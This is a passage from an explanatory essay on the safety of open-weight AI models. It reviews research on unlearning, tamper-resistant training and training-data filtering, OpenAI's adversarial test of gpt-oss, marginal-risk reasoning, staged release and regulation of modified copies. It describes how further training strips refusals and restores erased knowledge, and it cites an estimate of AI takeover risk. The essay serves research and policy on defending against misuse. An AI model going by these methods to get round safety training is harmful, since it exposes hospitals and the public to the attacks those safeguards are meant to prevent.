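Both methods usually start with a model that has already learnt the dangerous material, and that knowledge has often come back. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a 2024 experiment by Łucki and colleagues. When they further trained a model that had undergone RMU, as few as ten examples unrelated to the forgotten subject restored most of the hazardous capabilities. Those examples can't have taught the model about weapons, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The researchers concluded that unlearning was not meaningfully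 more robust than ordinary safety training, since both mainly hide knowledge.

Results from 2026 are only somewhat better. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that none of the several well-known unlearning methods tested could prevent a model from relearning what it had lost. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a survey by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, compares inventors' claims about their defences with the results of outside attacks. Inventors often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack the defences, the best ones last for several hundred steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

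*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) presents one of the newest methods, which adds tamper resistance to a standard unlearning method. It tests the method on multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, where guessing gives a score of about 25%. Ordinary unlearning reduced the model's score to 26%. After relearning from 60 samples, that model scored 63%, while the model with the added protection scored 36%. But relearning from 60 samples is a mild attack, and the figures come from the inventors' own tests, which have often proved optimistic for other methods.

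Another 2026 paper, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, proposes a more durable unlearning method but warns developers not to treat unlearning as a complete guarantee of safety. Its experiments tested the method against retraining but not against jailbreaks, which do not change the model's weights.

Unlearning can also remove harmless knowledge. Researchers usually check for this with questions on distant subjects such as law or history. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) points out that a model can lose much of the safe knowledge closest to the forgotten subject while its general score stays high, so the paper introduces a test with expert-level but harmless questions from just outside the forbidden area. A nurse would care about this area, and a developer that reports only a general score has not shown that the tutor can still help her with it.

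### Deep Ignorance

If knowledge is hard to erase from a model, a developer might do better to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering documents related to biological threats out of the training data.

The filter had two stages. The researchers first used a language model to draw up a list of terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. A program then searched every training document for those terms and kept any with fewer than two of them, which was more than 90% of the documents. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled examples identified which of the remaining documents to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

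The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model learned from unfiltered data. The strictest filter did not use the classifier and removed every document that the word list caught, 8.42% of the main training data. A weaker filter used the classifier in the last phase of training, where it removed about half as many documents as the strict filter.

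The standard test of the models' knowledge, WMDP-Bio, consists of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model can score 46% by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a second test in which the model assessed each possible answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second test. They showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

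A developer that tested both models only as released would have had little reason to choose filtering over circuit breaking. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better on the second test.

The difference appeared when the researchers altered the weights. They trained the models further on texts about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout and withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after their initial training. The researchers also trained the models on ordinary encyclopedia articles. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, while the filtered models gained no knowledge of biological threats. A clinic that adapted the tutor to its own records might therefore disable circuit breaking by accident.

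Filtering failed when someone supplied the missing information. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, asking for questions that experts could answer from memory but other people could not. The filtered models did well when given the abstract containing each answer. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, and the combination was the strongest defence overall. But no model withstood further training combined with a supplied text.

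This failure is less alarming because an attacker who can find the right abstract can read it himself. The questions were also meant to be easy for anyone who had the abstract, so they tested reading comprehension, not the ability to guide someone through laboratory work. A model might still help an attacker by explaining a paper he couldn't follow.

As a further defence, the researchers tried teaching the models false information about biological threats. This failed and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect the false documents still familiarised the models with the subject, which helped them guess.

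### Whether 10,000 steps are enough

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps of further training is not very many. Their own attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone able to run 100 steps could run several thousand more at little extra cost. Casper and colleagues note that an attack of thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars.

O'Brien and colleagues put more hope in the difficulty of getting the right texts. The WMDP datasets and tests, which also cover subjects other than biology, cost more than $200,000 to make. From this, the researchers estimate that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help to assemble good training material, and truly dangerous material might be harder to find. This is plausible, but nobody knows how good the material has to be, and the obstacle would matter much less to a state than to a lone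 attacker.

In a University of Oxford press release, Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper supports a weaker claim, that the models resisted a certain amount of training by particular methods, and it says that a different attack might have drawn out more. The models were also too weak to compete with other open-weight models of the same size, and the tests covered facts, not the ability to carry out a plan.

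### Other measurements of filtering

Two later studies also compared filtering with unlearning. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, because their models were too small to show dangerous capabilities. They hid individual medical words and phrases instead of removing whole documents, so a news article about irrigation could stay in the training data without its sentence on disease.

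The largest filtered model scored near chance on two sets of questions from medical exams. It did slightly worse in biology and not noticeably worse in other subjects. It predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the figure was about one-thirtieth.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved a small part of a model for biology. During training, texts labelled as biology could change only the weights in that part, and the researchers set those weights to zero at the end. The method handles labelling errors better than filtering does, because unlabelled biology texts also tend to change mostly the reserved weights. It slowed the model's learning of other subjects by about 6%.

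| Study | Largest model | Subject removed | Further training withstood, compared with safeguards added later |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights | Biological threats | More than 10 times as much |
| Rathi and Radford, whole documents | 1.8 billion weights | Medicine | 1.5 times as much |
| Rathi and Radford, words and phrases | 1.8 billion weights | Medicine | 13 times as much |
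| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million weights | Biology | About 7 times as much |

The studies measured somewhat different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested how well models held up under a long attack, while the others counted how many tokens a model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. Still, in every comparison, keeping knowledge out held up better than removing it later. The low figure for whole documents suggests that the size of the advantage depends heavily on how the developer filters. Shilov and colleagues found that strict filtering lasted as long as their own method. A model needed about 92 million tokens to recover from either, compared with 13 million for RMU.

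Rathi and Radford also tested a common worry about filtering, that a model may need to understand a danger to refuse to help with it. They trained their models to refuse medical questions. The model that had never seen the medical words refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, while still answering other questions. The model trained without whole medical documents did worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. So a developer can filter a model's training data and still teach it to refuse, at least when the refusal only has to cover a subject the model doesn't know.

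### What developers report about their own models

Commercial developers publish much less about filtering than these researchers do. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten of the most downloaded open-weight models of 2025. The documentation for six mentioned selecting training data for safety, though in some cases this referred to later safety training, not the main run. None of the documentation mentioned tamper-resistant training. Only OpenAI reported testing what hostile further training could do to its model, gpt-oss. Developers may have taken precautions that they did not describe.

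According to O'Brien and colleagues, none of the leading developers that had mentioned filtering by 2025 said precisely what they removed, how much they removed or how they judged the result. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much hazardous knowledge, or how much useful knowledge, those models lost.

The evidence on these developers' methods is mixed. Rathi and Radford cite a 2025 experiment on Anthropic's research blog as evidence that good filtering strongly suppresses abilities related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. But Casper and colleagues cite a study by Wallace and others in which a form of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. They think the details of the filter may explain the difference, and developers rarely publish those details.

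### Useful knowledge and missed documents

A filter that misses fewer harmful documents usually removes more harmless ones. Shilov and colleagues report that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the harmful documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flagged were harmful. The rest may have included virology that a nurse or a vaccine researcher needs.

Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could offer the filtered model to the public and a complete one to people it trusts. It could make the complete model by teaching the missing material to the filtered one, rather than training from scratch. This would answer the nurse's complaint, but the developer would have to host the complete model, because if it gave her the weights, one leaked copy would defeat the filter.

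Documents that a filter misses may have a disproportionate effect on a model. GPT-2, an early language model trained on English pages, learned some basic French because a few of those pages quoted French sentences. When Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some of their data, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. They could partly compensate by removing far more text, which somewhat weakened the model's other abilities.

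Filtering training data became more effective as Rathi and Radford's models grew, but their largest model was tiny by current standards. They warn that a much more capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. The developer may discover this only at the end of a long training run, and may then be tempted to release the model despite knowing it is less safe than planned.

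### Knowledge that a model can work out or look up

Even a perfect filter would remove only what the training texts state. Siddiqui and colleagues raised the problem that models might work out what was removed from the harmless facts that remain, and Casper and colleagues list it among the field's unsolved problems. Researchers have shown that models can infer things that no single training document says, but they can't yet predict when a model will infer something dangerous or how much harmless material it would need.

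A model with a search tool may not have to infer missing information, because it can look it up and use it, as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use an abstract. How much this matters depends on whether a model that lacks the knowledge but can search is as useful to an attacker as a model trained on it. Human experts find better answers online than beginners do because they know what to look for and which results to trust, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models, and of no safeguard against such searches that survives tampering.

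### Hacking and other general skills

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering training data seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. For example, removing toxic text did not consistently make models harder to turn toxic, and it made some easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can keep a model from stating precise scientific facts because those facts come from a small share of documents, but a model needs no particular knowledge to insult someone or try to help with a crime.

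Hacking seems to fall between these cases. Breaking into a computer may require certain facts, such as a known flaw in a particular program, and a filter could remove the pages that describe them. But much of the skill is reading code carefully and noticing where it does something its author did not intend. The tutor needs that skill to tell a student why his program never stops running. Encrypting files is also a routine task for backup software. A filter that removed everything useful to the man who attacked the hospital would probably leave a tutor that couldn't teach programming.

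Casper and colleagues regard it as an open question whether filtering training data can limit harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as offensive hacking is to defensive hacking. A developer could still remove malware and detailed accounts of attacks, which might slow down a beginner. The evidence from biology doesn't show that this would stop someone who already knows how to program.

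### What a developer can claim on the day of release

A developer can measure how often the official version of its model refuses harmful requests. If the model is popular, the developer should also expect someone to publish a version that does not refuse. It therefore can't claim that refusals will protect a hospital from an attacker who looks for such a version.

After unlearning, a developer can say that the model, as released, no longer answers certain questions, and a careful developer can also say how much related knowledge the model has kept. The developer should not claim to have removed the knowledge, because other models that passed similar tests recovered theirs after a little further training. For tamper-resistant training, the developer can add at most a list of the attacks that the model survived. Small changes in an attack can alter the result, so the list is more useful if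 outsiders chose the attacks.

A developer that has filtered its training data can make the strongest claim, provided it publishes enough for others to check. It can report what it removed, including how many harmless documents, and how much further training the model withstood. If it filtered out a broad area of science, it can also cite several experiments in which the effects of filtering lasted longer than safeguards added later. It has no comparable experiments to cite for ransomware. Even with good evidence, it can't say that the capability is absent, because an attack nobody has tried might succeed.

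## Open release when similar models exist and anyone can modify the copies

The tutor's developer cannot promise that nobody will use its published weights for help with ransomware. It may still argue that publishing them does little harm, because the man who attacked the hospital could have downloaded an equally capable model from another company. If so, withholding the tutor would not have protected the patients, and students and nurses would have gone without it.

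### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a way to test this defence. They define marginal risk as the extra risk of deliberate misuse that open models bring, compared with closed models or with older technology such as web search. Suppose ransomware would cost hospitals $50 million a year if the developer kept the tutor back and $52 million if it published the weights. The marginal risk is then

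$52 million − $50 million = $2 million

a year. It is still $2 million if half of all attackers switch to the tutor, because most of them would have managed without it.

To estimate the marginal risk of a particular misuse, Kapoor and colleagues recommend six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Find out how much of this harm people already do without open models.
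3. Find out what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainties.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" reviews seven earlier studies of misuse and finds that six did not complete every step of its framework for assessing the risk that open models add. Those six were not necessarily wrong, but none showed on its own that open models had made things worse.

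Kapoor and colleagues also assessed the marginal risk of open models in two cases. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images made without the subject's consent. People had long made these with Photoshop, but open image models let someone with no skill make them of a particular person, often on an ordinary laptop. They judged the risk low for finding flaws in software, since attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the new models too. The judgement about software dates from February 2024, when models were much worse at hacking, and Kapoor and colleagues expected such answers to change as models improved.

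The result depends on the alternative used for comparison. A developer that could host the tutor should compare publishing the weights with hosting it, as well as with never having built it. Kapoor and colleagues allow for this comparison but warn against assuming that a host's safeguards always work.

They also acknowledge that their method does not weigh the risks of a release against its benefits. This matters for the developer's defence, because if an equally good model is already free, clinics and nurses can download it as easily as criminals can. A developer that says its release adds almost nothing for attackers has to explain why it adds much more for everyone else. One good answer might be that the tutor teaches nurses in a language that other open models handle badly.

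### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to measure how much risk the release would add. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), they acted as an attacker who had technical skill and a budget of millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained the larger gpt-oss model until it almost never refused, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

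OpenAI compared the altered model with three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with its own closed model, o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level of danger, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats.

In OpenAI's biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, the altered model did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access. On most biology tests, at least one other open model matched or nearly matched the unaltered gpt-oss, though gpt-oss was clearly ahead on one about troubleshooting laboratory work. The extra training hardly improved gpt-oss's hacking. No model, including o3, could complete the simulated attacks on computer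 networks without hints.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to what open models could do in biology but did not substantially advance it. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The researchers gave gpt-oss hostile training, which is a more serious test than checking whether the official version refuses. They did not train the rival open models the same way, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already get from those models, making gpt-oss look worse by comparison than it was. But they may also have underestimated gpt-oss, because they used fairly simple tools and limited training data. Most of the tests measured harmless skills that an attacker would need, not attacks themselves.

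The comparison with o3 is weaker evidence for release than the comparison with the open models. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 that did not refuse, as a rough upper limit on what someone might get by tricking the public version. But OpenAI could monitor o3's users and close their accounts. An open model slightly less capable than o3 could still be more useful to a criminal, because nobody can take it away.

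### How far open models trail closed ones

The best closed models are usually ahead of anything an attacker can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, estimated their lead at less than a year on prominent benchmarks. In his August 2026 essay *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander put the lead at about six months and thought it had stayed there for several years.

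The lead also varies by task, from 5 to 22 months in a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI, cited in *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). A developer that wants to know what its tutor would add to ransomware attacks therefore needs to know how well other open models write ransomware, and a general score may mislead it.

The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time. If a closed model learns to break into hospital networks in January and open models can do it in July, hospitals have six months to find and repair the weaknesses, perhaps with the closed model's help. A developer that releases an open model with this ability in April halves that time. It can't defend itself by saying that closed models could already do the same thing, because the hospitals were relying on someone supervising how those models were used, and nobody supervises the copies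 of an open model.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. One of his examples is a scientist who helps develop chemical and biological weapons and says that someone else would do the work if he refused.

The excuse is sometimes true. Suppose a rival's model has been free to download for a year, is as easy to run as the tutor, and writes ransomware just as well. Every attacker who would use the tutor would otherwise use the rival's model with the same success, so publishing the tutor adds no harm.

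More often, the developer is guessing about what others will do. Suppose the first open model with a certain ability leads to H dollars of harm a year, and there is a probability q that someone else would publish an equivalent at the same time anyway. A release then adds an expected harm of

(1 − q) × H.

If H is $40 million and q is 90%, the release adds $4 million in harm. If q is really 50%, it adds $20 million. A developer that wants to publish has a reason to believe the higher value of q.

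Even if someone else is certain to publish an equivalent model, the timing may matter. If a rival would publish in six months, releasing the tutor now adds six months of harm, or $20 million. It also gives hospitals six fewer months to prepare, so the damage may continue after the rival's model appears.

The excuse that a release adds no harm because similar models exist also fails when several developers rely on it. Suppose two developers have equally capable models, and attackers will do $40 million of damage to hospitals if either or both are published. Each developer publishes, saying that its release adds nothing because the other will publish anyway. Neither release added any harm given the other, but the hospitals would have lost nothing if both developers had held back.

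Real developers can easily find such comparisons. Özcan and colleagues point out that Anthropic warned in 2025 that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make dangerous weapons, while an open model that DeepSeek updated that May scored higher on general benchmarks reported in July. Those benchmarks did not measure the danger Anthropic warned about, but another developer could still cite DeepSeek's release to justify its own. Whether a rival publishes may also depend on what the first developer does. If companies publish mainly because they expect competitors to, one company's public decision to wait could make the others more willing to wait.

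Glover also described a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat. Each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit can say he has harmed nobody, but the plates end up empty. Measuring marginal risk has the same problem when each developer compares its model with the best open model so far. If each of twenty releases adds $2 million of yearly harm to the one before, every developer can call its own contribution small, but hospitals end up losing $40 million more each year. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn about this, and recommend that developers consider a model's total risk as well as its marginal risk.

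If someone else would have supplied the same thing, that affects a supplier's blame less than it affects the harm they cause. Suppose a man tells a shopkeeper that he wants a gun to kill his wife, and the shopkeeper sells him one because the shop next door would have done so otherwise. The sale may not have made her death any more likely. But if that excused the shopkeeper, it would also excuse every other willing seller, and only the killer would be to blame. It seems better to ask what would have happened if all the willing sellers had refused.

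The tutor's developer is in a better position than the shopkeeper because it has heard no such plan and has many honest users to consider. Good evidence that withholding the tutor would protect nobody helps justify releasing it, even if the benefits are modest, but the developer must have that evidence when it decides. A developer that published the weights without checking, and later discovered that an equivalent model already existed, was lucky that its release added no harm, but it still showed too little concern for the people it might have endangered.

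### The case for open release

In July 2026 more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Meta, signed an open letter supporting open-weight AI. Anthropic did not sign, but said it supports open-weight models that lack dangerous capabilities. Alexander observes that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so Anthropic's position may soon exclude the best open models.

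Defenders of open release often argue first that outsiders can study and test a model more fully if they have its weights. Kapoor and colleagues add that companies regularly retire their hosted models, after which nobody can repeat an experiment on them.

Open release also protects privacy, since clinics and banks can keep their records in-house, and it helps small businesses compete. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million in early 2024. A small company could avoid that expense by building on the published weights, though it would still have to buy or rent processors from the few firms that dominate that market.

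Some defenders of open release care most about who controls the technology. Only the developer of a closed model decides what it may say, whereas people can alter an open model to suit their community. Alexander thinks open weights might determine whether people enter a future dominated by AI as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs".

Open models also help people defend themselves. A security team can adapt one to its own network and keep using it if a supplier cuts off access. The team can also use an open model if a hosted model's safeguards block its work, as happened to Hugging Face.

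### The case against

Critics reply that a mistaken release is permanent and that a licence may have little effect on people the developer cannot monitor. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, although the licence prohibited military use.

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a forum essay written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, estimates that open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average. Most of that average comes from a small chance of a pandemic. The essay assumes that COVID-19 killed 30 million people, so raising the yearly chance of an equally deadly pandemic by 0.1% would mean 30,000 expected deaths. The author thinks the increase would be somewhat more than 0.1%, but calls the estimate very uncertain.

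The author counts each death as a loss of $1 million to $10 million, for a total cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and doubts that the ordinary benefits of open release are that large. The author still concludes that such releases would probably do more good than harm. He or she puts the chance that AI systems will escape human control and take over at about 30%, and expects open weights to help outside researchers reduce it. This conclusion would change for models that could speed up AI research by about half, or could copy themselves and survive without human help.

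That conclusion depends heavily on how much the researchers gain. One reader objected that safety researchers had hardly used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with small ones. If so, developers could publish small models, withhold the most dangerous ones, and preserve most of the benefit. The author conceded that the benefit was uncertain and would be much smaller if companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models. By this reasoning, a company that could safely give researchers that access would have a much weaker case for publishing the weights.

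The author also refuses to campaign for these releases, and says that a company that made one without an impartial body's approval would be acting aggressively. This seems right, because many of the people who might die in a pandemic would have had no say in the decision.

Alexander is neutral about open weights, mostly for political reasons. He thinks governments rarely prepare for a disaster but react strongly to the first small one, so he expects them to restrict open models once criminals have used them to do serious damage. He expects hacking or a minor biological attack to prompt this. Biological attacks by people outside governments have usually failed, and the median death toll on the list he consulted is zero. He admits that such attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that the first one involving AI might not be small.

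This may be good advice for campaigners with limited influence, but it does not help a developer justify a release. If the developer expects its model to cause an attack that persuades the government to act, the value of that warning does not justify the deaths.

### Releasing in stages

Özcan and colleagues want a model's openness to depend on how safe its developer has shown it to be, rather than making developers choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Most models could stay fully open. If an advanced model crossed a danger threshold but was valuable to science, the developer could let approved researchers download the weights, as medical databases do with patients' records. Other researchers could work with the model in a closed environment without receiving the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these arrangements.

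The proposal needs common standards, and in 2025 there were none. One company could withhold a model as too dangerous while another published a similar one with little testing. In 2026 the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* offered a more detailed standard. Tse, Galeev and colleagues wrote it for Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models.

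The framework applies only to open models near the frontier of dangerous capabilities. Under the framework, developers should choose the training data carefully and estimate, before training, how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. Before release, they should attack the model as a skilled misuser would, give auditors full access to the weights, and compare the result with what people can already get. They should repeat the relevant tests after any major change, such as giving the model new tools. Tse and colleagues also want developers to treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, because only a host can limit what people do with a model.

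The developer then places the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | When a model belongs in it | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that others have stripped of safeguards | Publishes the weights with documentation and follows the effects |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further precautions | Releases in stages, limits access to approved users, or hosts the model while it considers publishing |
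| Red | The model crosses a line for unacceptable danger | Suspends the release |

Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. It first let selected security partners test the model, then gave wider access through its own servers, and published the weights only after completing its safety checks. A staged release gives defenders a head start, but once the weights are public, attackers have the same access to the model that the partners had.

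The framework calls for the most testing when an open model exceeds the best closed models, and much less when it is well below them. This saves small developers needless work, but comparison with closed models could be a poor guide to danger. If closed models keep improving, an open model well below them next year may be more dangerous than any open model today. The framework partly guards against this by setting absolute limits and calling for developers to review the combined effect of successive releases.

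The framework remains voluntary, and one of its two authors sells the kind of product it covers. That is a reason for outsiders to decide which zone a model belongs in, but a developer that rejects the framework still needs to explain what it does instead.

### Who answers for an altered copy

Suppose a clinic downloads the tutor and trains it further on its own medical notes. The training accidentally weakens the tutor's refusals, and the clinic publishes the new version to help other clinics. The man who wants to attack the hospital downloads this version. He is to blame for the attack, but the clinic and the original developer each had a chance to prevent it.

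*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes three ways a government could deal with downstream developers, the people who modify someone else's model. The government could regulate them directly, require the original developer to reduce the risks of modification, or rely on voluntary guidance and existing tort law.

Regulating downstream developers directly would reach the person who made the dangerous change, but there are thousands of these developers in many countries, and some are individuals who could not handle much paperwork. They may also not understand the model they are changing. A clinic that modifies a tutoring model, for example, may not know enough about its training to see what the changes have damaged. The original developer knows more but cannot predict every change, and many of the controls it might use on its own servers do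 not work on published weights.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with the original developer. When assessing its model, the developer should consider how others are likely to modify it, identify which changes would create unacceptable risks, and add safeguards where it can. Downstream developers should be regulated only if this proves inadequate, and only if they knowingly make significant changes to a regulated model's safeguards or have other reason to think their changes are dangerous. They would then have to register and show that the new version is acceptably safe.

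Under European Union rules, someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become its "provider", with legal duties of their own. According to *General-purpose AI models*, a summary by the law firm CMS, this happens when the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm). As a rough guide, the modification must use more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as an exceptional case.

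Very few people who remove safeguards would reach the one-third mark. If a model took 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetical operations to train, someone modifying it would have to use more than 10²⁵ to pass that mark. Williams and colleagues report that further training typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training. At 1%, it would use 3 × 10²³ operations, about a thirtieth of the amount needed. The mark is only a guide, so a regulator might still decide that removing the safeguards had changed the systemic risk significantly. But under the mark alone, neither the clinic nor a criminal who had removed the refusals on purpose would have new duties.

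A modifier that becomes a provider usually has duties only for the modification. However, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* says that anyone who becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk must meet all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission. Both the modifier and the original provider may have to comply, according to *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May.

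These rules divide up regulatory work but do not settle who is to blame. Tse and colleagues treat responsibility for harmful modified copies as an open question. But if a developer must try to prevent misuse it can foresee, it is hard to see why that duty should end when someone alters a copy in a way the developer could also foresee. The developer of a popular open model can be almost certain that somebody will remove its refusals. It should therefore decide whether to publish the tutor by considering what the tutor would do without its refusals.

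Other changes are harder to foresee and add more of the danger. Suppose a wealthy group spends years collecting secret research on pathogens and trains the tutor on it. The tutor's general skill helps, but the group has supplied the dangerous knowledge, and another open model might have worked just as well. If the developer had no reason to expect this, it would deserve little or no blame. It would deserve more if its tests had shown that a few days of training on public papers would produce much the same model.

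The clinic's mistake falls between these cases. The developer could have warned that ordinary further training may weaken refusals, and supplied a simple test for the clinic to run before publishing. If the developer did both and the clinic ignored the warning, the clinic is at fault for publishing its version untested. The developer is still responsible for its own decision to publish, because the man could have removed the refusals himself.
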